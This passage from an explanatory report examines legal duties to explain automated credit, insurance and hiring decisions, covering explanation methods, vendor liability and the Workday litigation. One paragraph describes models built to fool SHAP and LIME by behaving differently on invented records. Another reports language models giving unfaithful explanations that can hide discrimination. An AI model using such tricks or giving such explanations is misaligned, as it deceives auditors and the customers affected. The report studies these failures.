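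With this kind of explanation, the insurer could tell the delivery driver that it would have accepted her without the conviction (seven points), with a postcode that carried no points (seven), or at the age of 25 (six). Under Regulation B's approach, it could write just "driving record, area, age", and she would not know whether one change would be enough or whether she needed all three.

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that trade secrets prevented it from saying more. The Court held that a firm making this claim must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's personal data. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that a country may not decide the outcome in advance. New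 York expects an insurer to give specific reasons even if it claims secrecy, while the EU lets an independent body examine the secret first. The EU procedure may reveal more, but it is slow. The Court ruled more than five years after the Austrian judgment in CK's favour.

The judgment interprets the GDPR as it stood in February 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, that would reword the article on automated decisions and let firms refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection. Depending on how courts read the second change, firms might use it to deny explanations to customers who want them mainly to challenge a refusal.

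### What customers can do with the reasons

The five duties differ in how well they serve the four purposes:

| | Correcting errors | Improving one's chances | Contesting the decision | Detecting discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regulation B** | Names the factor but not the data behind it | Names the factor but not what would be enough | Gives reasons but no right to a new decision | Commits the lender to reasons that others can check |
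| **Fair Credit Reporting Act** | Works well for errors in the report, if the customer gets a notice | Helps only if the notice lists a score's key factors | Customer can dispute the report, not the decision | Almost no help |
| **Model Act 670** | Gives the facts and their sources | Gives facts but not their weight | Customer can dispute the facts | Commits the insurer to reasons and facts |
| **Washington's rule** | Names the factor; customer can ask for more | Names factors, with no amounts before 2029 | Gives reasons but no right to a new decision | Can reveal that gender or marital status raised the price |
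| **GDPR** | Customer can also see and correct her data | Works well if the firm says what would have changed the result | Customer can usually ask for a human to review the decision | Other people's data may go to a regulator or court |

The GDPR helps customers most in contesting a decision, because the Court treated that as the main purpose of the explanation. When a firm may make an automated decision because it is necessary for a contract or because the customer has agreed, she can give her point of view and have a person intervene. The American duties include no equivalent rights, so an applicant who persuades a lender that its reason is unreasonable has no right to the loan or even to have the decision reconsidered. But the American duties also apply when an employee made the decision, and the European right to an explanation of the logic generally does not.

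Accurate reasons do not always help people improve their chances. Age contributed most to the delivery driver's total, so a truthful list would put it first, but she can do nothing about it except wait. An insurer that mentioned only things she could change would give her more practical advice but a less honest explanation. Regulation B puts accuracy first by forbidding lenders to leave out a principal reason. A firm that describes what would have changed the result has more choice over which factors to include, so it could mention her postcode and leave out her age.

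All five duties are weak at detecting discrimination because none routinely requires firms to tell customers how they treated anyone else. Written reasons can still become evidence. An underwriter who refuses someone because of her ethnic origin will not admit it but must still give a written reason, and a lawyer can then check whether the insurer accepted other people with the same record. If the insurer gives a different reason in court, a judge may conclude that the first was a pretext.

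This works less well against proxies, because a firm can truthfully report the factors its model used even when the model discriminates. If an insurer's model relied on the clothes-shop loyalty card, the insurer could accurately list "retail data" or even the card itself, and the customer would still not know that most cardholders were women. The list of other people's scores that the expert wanted for CK would have been more useful here, provided it also showed which group each person belonged to.

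## Can a complex model supply accurate reasons?

A lender that must state its principal reasons first has to work out what they were, which can be difficult even with a scoring system simple enough to use by hand. Suppose a lender awards points for payment history, length of credit history and credit use, with more points for people who have borrowed less of their available credit. It accepts anyone with at least 100 points. An applicant scores 70, and the lender looks for the reasons by comparing her points with other people's.

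| | Payment history | Length of history | Credit use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | 20 | 35 | 15 | 70 |
| Average of all applicants | 35 | 45 | 35 | 115 |
| *Her shortfall* | 15 | 10 | **20** | 45 |
| Average of applicants just above the cut-off | 38 | 40 | 25 | 103 |
| *Her shortfall* | **18** | 5 | 10 | 33 |

A refused applicant's largest shortfall might be in credit use when she is compared with the average applicant, but in payment history when she is compared with applicants who only just passed. The official commentary on Regulation B gives both comparisons as examples of acceptable methods for choosing which reasons to state. Two lenders with identical scoring systems could therefore refuse her and lawfully list different reasons first, and both reasons would be accurate.

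Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* for comparing applicants with people near the cut-off. A notice should tell the applicant where she fell short of acceptance, and a comparison with much stronger applicants may point to improvements she did not need.

The choice of comparison group matters for machine-learning models too. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, studied gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees. They simulated the credit records, so they knew each applicant's true risk. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, first picked at random and then picked because the model treated them as most similar. The switch changed the leading reason for refusal in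 32 per cent of cases. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed it in only about 7 per cent, so the comparison group mattered much more than the model's errors.

One of the simulated applicants had a seriously overdue account and was using 53 per cent of the available credit. The random group also used 53 per cent on average, so the overdue account was the main reason when the applicant was compared with them. The similar group had all missed payments too but used only 27 per cent of their credit, so credit use became the main reason. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change in reasons was unusually large.

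### Shapley values

With a points score, the lender can at least see what each factor contributed. In a complex model, the effect of one factor may depend on another, so the lender needs a rule for dividing the result among the factors. The most common rule comes from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in the early 1950s how to share the gains from cooperation among the people who produced them. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, proposes using this rule to choose the reasons for refusing credit.

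The calculation starts with a reference customer, such as someone the lender accepted. It switches the factors one at a time to the applicant's values and records how much each switch changes the model's output. Because the answer depends on the order of the switches, the method averages over every possible order. The Shapley value of factor *i* is:

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ], summed over every set *S* of factors that leaves out *i*

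Here *n* is the number of factors, |*S*| is the number in the set *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when the factors in *S* have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference customer's. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in *S* come before *i*. The second is the change in output from switching *i* to the applicant's value after those factors.

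Suppose a motor insurer uses a model to set its prices. The reference customer, a 50-year-old with an ordinary car, pays £500. A 20-year-old with the same car would pay £600, and a 50-year-old with a powerful car would pay £550. A 20-year-old with a powerful car pays £850, because the combination is especially risky.

| | Added by age | Added by car |
|---|---|---|
| Age switched first | £100 | £250 |
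| Car switched first | £300 | £50 |
| **Shapley value** | **£200** | **£150** |

The two values add up to the £350 difference, which is the method's main attraction. But £200 of that difference arises only when a young driver has a powerful car, and the method assigns half of it to each factor by convention. The insurer could just as well list the combination as a separate reason.

Splitting a joint effect between two factors can keep a useful reason off a notice. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy credit use add 4 units to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 units and recent credit applications add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 units equally between the short history and the heavy use, so a notice limited to the two largest factors lists missed payments and recent applications. Yet reducing credit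 use alone would remove 4 units, more than correcting either listed factor. If the credit-use figure was wrong, the applicant would not learn from the notice that it was worth checking.

Ranking factors by how much each would change the result on its own does not solve the problem. If a penalty applies when either of two things is wrong, and both are wrong, correcting only one makes no difference, so the ranking would leave out both.

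The method also assumes that the model produces sensible results for mixtures of two customers. Some mixtures describe people who could not exist, such as a 20-year-old with 25 years' driving experience. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid some of these by switching a borrower's credit limit, balance and percentage of the limit used together, since any two of these determine the third.

Exact calculation is also slow. With six groups of factors, the model has to run on 64 combinations for each reference customer. With two hundred separate factors, there are more than 10⁶⁰ combinations, so firms approximate, most often with a software package called SHAP. Another tool, LIME, creates slightly altered copies of the applicant's data, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear formula to the results. This works only if such a formula describes the model well enough near that applicant.

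### Counterfactual explanations

In CK's case, the EU Court of Justice suggested telling the customer what would have changed the result. This is called a counterfactual explanation ("you would have been accepted if..."). The legal scholar Sandra Wachter and her colleagues Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed it in 2017 as a way to explain decisions without describing the model. A program searches for the smallest change to the applicant's record that would reverse the decision.

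The applicant with 70 points needs 30 more to pass. She could get them by earning 45 points for credit use instead of 15, if the scale goes that high, or by earning 38 for payment history and 27 for credit use. Which change is smaller depends on how the lender measures effort. A borrower with savings can pay off a credit card in a month, but missed payments stay on a credit file for years.

Counterfactuals avoid the problem of dividing a joint effect. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, if removing 4 units were enough for acceptance, the search would find that reducing credit use was sufficient. However, the method assumes that the rest of the applicant's record stays the same while she makes the change. A lender that presents the result as advice also assumes that the model and the cut-off will be the same when she applies again.

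### Do these tools find the right factors?

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), a study with the US research organisation FinRegLab, is the most detailed independent test on consumer loans. The researchers trained several models on credit bureau records. One was a relatively simple logistic regression with 44 inputs. The complex ones, a neural network and a set of gradient-boosted trees, could use 652 inputs. Five companies and the researchers then applied SHAP or LIME to find the four factors that counted most against each of 3,000 refused applicants.

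Nobody knew the true reasons, so the researchers used indirect tests. In one, they looked for other applicants who closely matched the refused person on the four factors. If the model had accepted many of those applicants, something else must have mattered. In another, they changed the refused person's four factors, favourably where possible, and checked whether the model would then accept that person. They also compared the tools' answers with one another.

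| Test | Model | SHAP | LIME | Four random factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching applicants accepted (lower is better) | Complex | 4% | 28% | 33% |
| | Logistic regression | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Refused applicants accepted after the change (higher is better) | Complex | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| | Logistic regression | 9% | 16% | 2% |
| Factors in common between two tools, out of four | Complex | 1.8 | 0.3 | – |
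| | Logistic regression | 2.4 | 1.1 | – |

The SHAP figures are for versions that ranked factors by how much they counted against the applicant. Other versions ranked factors by the size of their effect in either direction, so they could list something that had helped the applicant, and they did worse on the complex models. One bad setup choice can therefore give a lender poor reasons from a good method.

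With a suitable set-up, the tools described the complex models about as well as the simple one. More than half of the factors they identified still differed from one tool to another, partly because the complex models used many versions of the same information, such as payments 30, 60 and 90 days late. Grouping similar factors raised the overlap on complex models from 1.8 to about 2.3 factors out of four. The study could not test the wording of actual notices, because the credit bureau had hidden the names of some factors from the companies.

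Blattner and Spiess also asked companies for a short list of changes that would get each applicant accepted within a year. For the logistic regression, the suggestions worked for 80 per cent of applicants on average, with about eight changes each. For the gradient-boosted trees, they worked for only 36 per cent, with an average of 62 changes. The most successful tool's suggestions for that model worked for 98 per cent of applicants, but required 235 changes per person. About a quarter of the proposed changes to that model's inputs were outside the range seen in real borrowers' records over a year. Some of the applicants were far below the standard for acceptance, so people who narrowly missed it would probably find it easier to get accepted.

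For more than a third of applicants assessed by the complex models, the reasons a company gave and the changes it recommended had no factor in common. A lender that wants to give both accurate reasons and useful advice may therefore need a separate list for each.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure accuracy. Suppose a lender refuses anyone with either a bankruptcy or a recent default, and an applicant has both. Her notice mentions only the bankruptcy. One common test, sufficiency, is whether the listed factor would have been enough for a refusal, and the notice passes. Another, comprehensiveness, is whether the decision would change without that factor, and the notice fails because the default remains. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the word "accurate" does not determine which test to use, so a firm has to justify its choice by the purpose of the notice.

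A dishonest firm can also design a model to make these tools give misleading explanations. LIME and SHAP both run the model on invented customers, who often look unlike real ones. In 2020 the computer scientist Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that exploited this. When a record looked real, the model based its decision on a protected characteristic, such as sex in a set of credit data. When a record looked invented, the model used a harmless factor instead, and the tools often reported that factor as the most important.

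An investigator with the code and real customer records could uncover that trick. It would be harder to object to a lender that chose a convenient comparison group. To avoid mentioning credit use, for example, the lender could compare the applicant with people who had borrowed as heavily as she did and narrowly passed.

### Language models that explain their own decisions

A firm that uses a language model to assess applications can ask it for reasons in plain English. The explanation usually reads well, but it is separately generated text and may not match what affected the decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes incomplete explanations, which omit factors that influenced the answer, from unsound ones, which cite factors that did not. Regulation B prohibits both in a credit notice.

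AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do*, tested four small open models on financial data, including loan repayments and company bankruptcies. They asked each model to say whether each factor would have a positive, negative or neutral effect and explain why. They then used SHAP to measure the factor's actual effect on the model's predictions. The models' answers matched the SHAP results for 29 to 57 per cent of factors, depending on the model, while guessing would match about 33 per cent.

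AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models based their answers on the factors' names, treating anything called "profit" as good. The models also predicted poorly, and the question was about each factor in general, not about a particular applicant. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) reports closer agreement between models' explanations and their predictions, but with exceptions. In one model's explanation, higher debt relative to income made repayment less likely, but at high levels of debt, its measured predictions of repayment rose with that ratio.

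Larger models do better. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and versions of Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Each model answered a question, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. Other models then tried to predict its answer for a slightly different patient, with and without seeing the explanation. They made 11 to 37 per cent fewer errors when they saw it. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer.

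Between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the next answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, a car could continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and cited a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, which again killed the men. Such an explanation could hide discrimination, though this was not the usual pattern. When models predicted people's incomes, changes in education and occupation made misleading explanations more likely, but changes in sex, race or age did not.

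In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) had small open models answer quiz questions by choosing among short profiles and name a fact missing from a profile they had ruled out. Rastogi then tested each reason by adding a sentence that supplied the missing fact and asking again. In one run, this changed the choice more often than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the result did not repeat with three other models. In an earlier pilot, about 32 per cent of the specific reasons were plainly false because the "missing" fact was already in the profile. The equivalent error in a credit notice would be telling an applicant that she had supplied no proof of income when it was in her file.

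Language models can also give different answers and explanations when someone asks the same question twice. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing accuracy tests do not account for this. A firm would be safer if it found its reasons by changing the applicant's details and rerunning the model several times, and used the language model only to put the results into words.

### What simpler models cost in accuracy

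A firm can avoid some of these problems by using a model that people can inspect directly. How much accuracy it gives up depends on the model and the data. In random pairs of one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, Blattner and Spiess's logistic regression rated the defaulter as the greater risk 82 per cent of the time, and their gradient-boosted trees did so 87 per cent of the time. Some of that gap may be because the regression used only 44 inputs.

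Results from six models that companies built for the study suggest a smaller loss of performance. One company designed its model for transparency and used just 20 inputs. The study does not link results to companies, but the weakest of the six models scored 84 per cent, so the transparent model was less than three percentage points behind the best. That gap could still lead a large lender to make many wrong decisions.

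Other researchers have found that simpler models lose almost no accuracy. In 2018, the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to explain complex models of home-equity borrowers. A team led by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin entered a model that needed no separate explanation and reported that it was about as accurate as the complex ones they had tried. In insurance, the actuarial researchers Roel Henckaerts, Katrien Antonio and Marie-Pier Côté used a complex model to decide how to group customers, then fitted a generalised linear model to those groups. On six public datasets, the simpler model predicted the number of claims nearly as well as the complex one.

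A firm can also restrict a complex model so that certain factors always work in one direction, which would prevent some baffling reasons. One of Sudjianto and Burakov's simulated applicants had a credit history of more than 24 years, and its length counted against the applicant. They had designed the simulation so that a short history lowered the risk for people who used much of their available credit. A lender with real data would have to decide whether such a pattern was genuine.

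A transparent model's calculations are fully visible, so nobody has to estimate how much each factor contributed to a score. But the lender still has to choose a comparison group. The three-factor points score is as transparent as a model can be, yet it produced two different leading reasons for the same applicant, depending on the comparison group.

### Can people explain their own judgments?

People are often wrong about why they decided something. In a 1977 article, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None gave position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it had affected them.

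Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran a test similar to AlMarri and colleagues', but with people. Students read a file about a woman applying for a job and rated her on several qualities. The researchers varied details such as her looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview, so they could measure the effect of each. Except for the intelligence ratings, the students' accounts of what had influenced them bore little relation to the measured effects. Their accounts closely resembled the guesses of people who had not read the file, which suggests that both groups relied on common ideas about what ought to matter.

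Reasons can also change to fit a decision. In experiments published in 2004, Michael Norton, Joseph Vandello and John Darley asked people to choose between a man and a woman to manage a construction company. One candidate had more education and the other had more experience. People tended to choose the man whichever advantage he had, and to describe that advantage as the important one. Each explanation was plausible by itself, and the bias showed only when the researchers compared many decisions.

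Expertise does not reliably help people understand how they make their judgments. In a small 1972 study, Paul Slovic and colleagues compared how much weight stockbrokers thought they gave to each piece of information with the weights implied by their recommendations. The brokers with the longest careers understood their own judgments least well.

Other psychologists think this evidence makes people look worse than they are. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can accurately report their thoughts as they have them, and make mistakes mainly when they have to reconstruct them later. If so, an underwriter should write down her reasons as she decides. Barry Reilly and Michael Doherty found that people who could not correctly state how much weight they gave each factor could often pick out their own set of weights from among other people's.

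The duty to give accurate reasons is worded much the same for people and models, but in practice it is stricter for models. A loan officer who read an applicant's income and debts but refused him on a hunch could give "income" as the reason, and it would be hard to prove that income made no difference. If a lender falsely gave the same reason for a model's decision, anyone who reran the model with a higher income could show that it was false. Models therefore face more scrutiny, even though there is little evidence that their reasons are less accurate than people's.

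A false reason misleads the customer just as much whether a person or a model produced it, so models should not be held to a lower standard. People's reasons probably need more careful checking. A lender cannot rerun an officer's decision, but it can analyse several hundred of her decisions to see whether the factors she cites predict which applicants she refuses.

### Do customers understand and use the reasons?

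Researchers have studied how to generate reasons much more than how customers use them. Even an accurate list may lose a lot of information by the time it reaches the customer. Blattner and Spiess point out that lenders translate technical factors into standard phrases, and that they have to explain a decision from a model with thousands of inputs in about four reasons.

Customers could benefit from checking. For a 2012 report to Congress, the US Federal Trade Commission helped about 1,000 people review their credit reports. About one in five disputed an error that a credit bureau then corrected, and about one in twenty had errors serious enough that correcting them could lead to cheaper credit. Because these people had help, the study does not show how many would act on a letter alone.

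The best evidence that information changes behaviour comes from research on credit scores. Tatiana Homonoff, Rourke O'Brien and Abigail Sussman (2021) ran an experiment with more than 400,000 American student-loan borrowers, some of whom received messages saying they could look up their score. Those borrowers made fewer late payments and their scores rose slightly. They were also less likely to overestimate their scores, which may be why they changed their behaviour.

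Those borrowers had not recently been refused a loan, and the messages reminded them repeatedly, whereas a lender usually sends an adverse-action notice only once. A lender could test its notices in the same way by sending half of its refused applicants the usual list of reasons and the other half a counterfactual explanation, then comparing how many in each group corrected an error or qualified within a year.

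## Who is responsible when a vendor's model shapes the decision?

A firm that refuses an applicant has often bought the model behind the decision. A motor insurer might buy driving records from one company and a risk score from another, then have an underwriter approve the result. If the refusal breaks an activity-level duty, the insurer is liable because it refused the cover.

The US Supreme Court applied this principle in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983). Arizona let its employees choose a pension from several insurance companies, all of which used mortality tables to set smaller monthly payments for women than for men. The Court held that the state had discriminated, although it had not drawn up the tables. It said that an employer that cannot find a lawful benefit on the market must provide one itself or offer none.

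Connecticut has applied a similar principle to AI since October 2026, when a state law barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. This may change little, since an employer that blamed its software would probably have lost under federal law anyway.

It is less clear whether the tool's maker is also liable, because most of these duties fall on employers, lenders or insurers, and a software company can argue that it is none of these.

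### The case against Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. In February 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers that had turned him down.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out what he alleges. Since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform, and every application had failed. The requirements for one job at Hewlett Packard matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. Another employer rejected him at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. His CV showed that he had graduated in 1995 from Morehouse College, a historically Black college for men, so software could have inferred his race and approximate age. Some employers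 also required a personality test, and he says people with depression tend to do worse on it.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 because it did not show that the employment statutes covered Workday. His second complaint argued that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent of the employers. In July 2024 Lin rejected the employment agency argument because an employment agency finds candidates, and Mobley had found the jobs himself. She accepted that Workday could be an agent, so she did not need to decide whether it was an indirect employer.

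She started from the federal employment discrimination statutes, which define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. Appeals courts in other parts of the country had held that an outside company is such an agent if an employer delegates a traditional employer's function to it. Rejecting applicants is one of those functions. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's software recommended some candidates and rejected others, and so did more than apply the employers' own criteria.

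Workday argued that the word "agent" makes employers liable for what their agents do, but does not make the agents themselves liable. Lin replied with a hypothetical in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who use it don't know. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be liable for the intentional discrimination in that case.

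Lin also refused to treat software differently from people. Earlier courts had looked at which function the employer delegated, not how the agent carried it out. One had held a pension administrator liable for using mortality tables that led to lower benefits for women. Lin wrote that, under Workday's argument, the administrator could have escaped liability by selling the employer an automated system that did the same calculations. She added that an "artificial distinction" between software and human decision-makers could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

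Most software companies are still not agents under this ruling. If an employer sorts applicants by birth date in a spreadsheet and discards everyone over 40, the company that made the spreadsheet took no part in the decision. Workday's product is harder to classify because an employer may choose the skills it wants, while Workday's model judges which CVs show them. Workday sees this as carrying out the customer's instructions. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying that its tools "do not make hiring decisions" and that customers keep full control.

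Judge Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew its tools had discriminatory effects, but knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. Mobley can ask to revive those claims if he finds evidence of intent.

### From one applicant to 15,000

In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally let other applicants aged 40 or over join the age claim. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that the test at this stage is lenient and passing it only means applicants can be told about the case and choose to join. Once the parties have gathered evidence, Workday can ask the judge to split the group into individual lawsuits.

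Workday argued that nobody could belong to the group because its software did not recommend applicants or screen them out. But its Candidate Skills Match feature compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin held that a tool can take part in a decision without automatically rejecting anyone, so an applicant rated "low" could qualify, though people screened only by criteria the employer had chosen could not. Applicants did not have to show that they would have got the job, because the alleged injury was having to compete on unequal terms.

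According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's record of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin extended the group in July 2025 to people assessed by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired. More than 15,000 people have joined.

Three rulings in 2026 decided which claims could continue. On 6 March Lin held that job applicants, not only existing employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute. She also dismissed two sets of claims but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite them. One was brought under California law by people with no stated connection to the state. The other, according to Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, came from a woman with cancer and asthma who had not explained how software could detect either condition.

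Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin let both claims proceed on 22 June after the plaintiffs strengthened them. The plaintiffs now said that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters, and that software could infer illness from signs such as medical leave. Lin rejected Workday's argument that under California law an agent should be liable only if its customers were, because the state's highest court had already held that such an agent is directly liable for its own part in a regulated activity. She dismissed one plaintiff's claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and struck out a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff, because she had not given permission to add either. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal the ruling on age claims, according to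 Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The rulings so far leave the most important facts open:

| Question | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can an employer's outside agent be liable in its own right? | Yes, in this court's view |
| Is Workday an employment agency? | No, on the facts alleged |
| Did employers delegate hiring decisions to Workday? | Plausibly alleged, not proved |
| Can job applicants bring disparate-impact claims over age? | Yes in this court; two federal appeal courts elsewhere have said no |
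| Did Workday intend to discriminate? | Claim dismissed, but new evidence could revive it |
| Did the software disadvantage older, Black, female or disabled applicants? | Undecided |
| Can applicants sue as a group? | Provisionally for age; hearing on 9 March 2027 |

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to bring their other claims as a class action. On 10 November Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age group. Workday argues that employers decide whom to reject, so a court would have to examine each job separately to decide whether Workday acted as an agent. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Bot Mutiny's news report on the filings, describes two more of Workday's arguments, both about proof. The first is that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday and others had handed over did not include it. The second is that the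 plaintiffs describe the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

The comparison between employers is a serious objection because it suggests that we cannot tell from the rejections alone what the software did. Figures in Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) also support this objection. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made about 27 million offers, or roughly one for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, the chance of 100 applications all failing would be less than 1 in 2,000. That is rare for one person, but among millions of applicants it would happen to many people by chance.

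Workday's comparison doesn't show that the software is free of age bias either. Employers reject most applicants anyway, so a tool could lower older people's chances from 8 per cent to 5 per cent and nearly all of them would still report rejection or silence. A proper test would need data on age to compare how older and younger applicants fared at similar employers with the features on and off.

Other laws can also cover vendors, though their wording differs. Regulation B's definition of a creditor includes anyone who regularly participates in credit decisions, so a company that scores loan applicants could face an argument similar to the one against Workday. The Fair Housing Act can apply to companies other than landlords. In 2023 a federal court in Massachusetts let tenants' claims under the Act go forward against SafeRent, whose scores landlords used to screen applicants. SafeRent settled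 the following year for about $2.3 million without admitting liability.

### Insurers, data suppliers and model vendors

Insurance law puts most of the responsibility on the insurer. State unfair trade practices acts apply to people in the business of insurance, and a company that only licenses a pricing model to an insurer will usually say it is not in that business. Regulators therefore supervise vendors mostly through the insurers that use them. The homeowners in *Huskey* sued State Farm and tried to get evidence from its software suppliers.

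Data suppliers have more duties of their own. Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an agency that sells consumer reports must follow reasonable procedures to make them as accurate as possible, and must investigate when a customer disputes an entry. If a report covered by the Act lists someone else's speeding conviction under the delivery driver's name, the supplier must correct it, but only the insurer can then change its decision. Many states have adopted a model law that makes insurers reassess a customer within 30 days of learning that her credit information was wrong, but that law does not cover a conviction reported by mistake.

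A model vendor may have no direct duty to the customer. Suppose the driving record is correct but the vendor's model counts it twice, once as a conviction and once as a "recent court event". The data supplier has done nothing wrong, but the insurer is charging too much for the risk, which the cost standard forbids. The insurer may not be able to find the error without the vendor's help.

The insurer's contract with the vendor therefore matters. In its model bulletin on AI, the NAIC expects insurers to investigate vendors before using their systems. Where appropriate and available, it also expects contracts that let the insurer audit the vendor or see an independent audit, and that require the vendor to cooperate with regulators. An insurer would need more than this to meet the duties described in earlier sections. It would want a list of the model's inputs, warning before the vendor changes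 the model, the right to run its own test cases, and a record of each score with the factors behind it. Without that record, it cannot give customers accurate reasons.

Large insurers can insist on such terms, but a small one may have to accept the vendor's standard contract or do without the product, which is presumably why the bulletin includes the words "where appropriate and available". In 2024 the NAIC set up a task force to consider how regulators could oversee vendors more directly.

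A contract can also make the vendor reimburse the insurer, but the insurer remains responsible to its customers. If an insurer had to refund $5 million to overcharged customers and its contract limited the vendor's liability to one year's fee of $400,000, the insurer would have to cover the other $4.6 million. If the vendor went bankrupt, the insurer would still owe customers their refunds.

Confidentiality terms can make it harder to test a model for disparities. Workday's customers forbid it to look at applicants' personal data, except under a court order. This protects applicants' privacy, but it also prevents Workday, which knows how the model works, from routinely checking its effects. The employers hold the data but cannot examine the model. An insurer and its vendor could have the same problem unless they agree on who will test for disparities and with what data.

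### When a model recommends and a person signs

Employers faced this question before they used models, because one manager often recommends a dismissal and another approves it. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), supervisors hostile to an employee's military service made accusations against him, and a more senior manager without that hostility dismissed him. The Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable if a biased supervisor acts with the intent to cause a dismissal and that act is a proximate cause of it, even if an unbiased manager makes the final decision.

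The intent requirement for disparate treatment is hard to apply to software, since a model has no hostility or intentions. A court would have to look for intent in the people who built, chose or used the model. Disparate impact claims do not raise this problem, because the claimant does not have to prove intent.

A person may also sign a decision after very little review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. At that speed, the doctors can hardly have read the patients' files. Cigna's software simply matched diagnoses with lists of approved tests. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up payment for routine procedures.

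Counting how often reviewers overrule a model does not show how much it influences them. If an underwriter accepts 98 per cent of a model's recommended refusals, she may be approving them without thought, or the model may be good. An insurer could find out by hiding the recommendation on a random sample of files. Suppose underwriters refuse 98 per cent of the applicants the model recommends refusing when they see the recommendation. If they refuse only 60 per cent when they don't see it, the recommendation is changing many of the decisions. If they still refuse 95 per cent, they mostly reach the same view themselves.

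In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving both a lender and the vendor that had scored its applicant. The vendor, a German credit agency called SCHUFA, scores how likely people are to repay. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency what data it held on her and how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and an outline of its method, but said the factors and their weights were trade secrets. It also said it only supplied information and the bank made the decision.

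If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, an employee's involvement at the bank could have taken the whole case outside GDPR Article 22. The Court avoided this by holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, a rule that also mattered in CK's case. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal of a consumer loan.

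Like Judge Lin, the Court was concerned about a gap in protection. SCHUFA knew how it had calculated the score but would have owed no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, while the bank, which might have owed one, usually would not have known the method. Treating the score as a decision put the duty on SCHUFA, which could fulfil it. It also meant that SCHUFA needed an exception under Article 22 to score people this way, and the Court left the German court to check whether national law provided a valid one.

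The test depends on what the lender does with the score, which the agency may not control or even know. A bank that refuses 97 of every 100 low scorers clearly draws strongly on the score, while one that refuses 55 after reading their files may not. The same SCHUFA score could therefore count as a decision at one bank but only as information at another. The Court did not say what percentage of refusals would meet the test. Under Colorado's 2026 law, the test is whether a system "materially influences" a decision.

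### Medicare Advantage and the nH Predict tool

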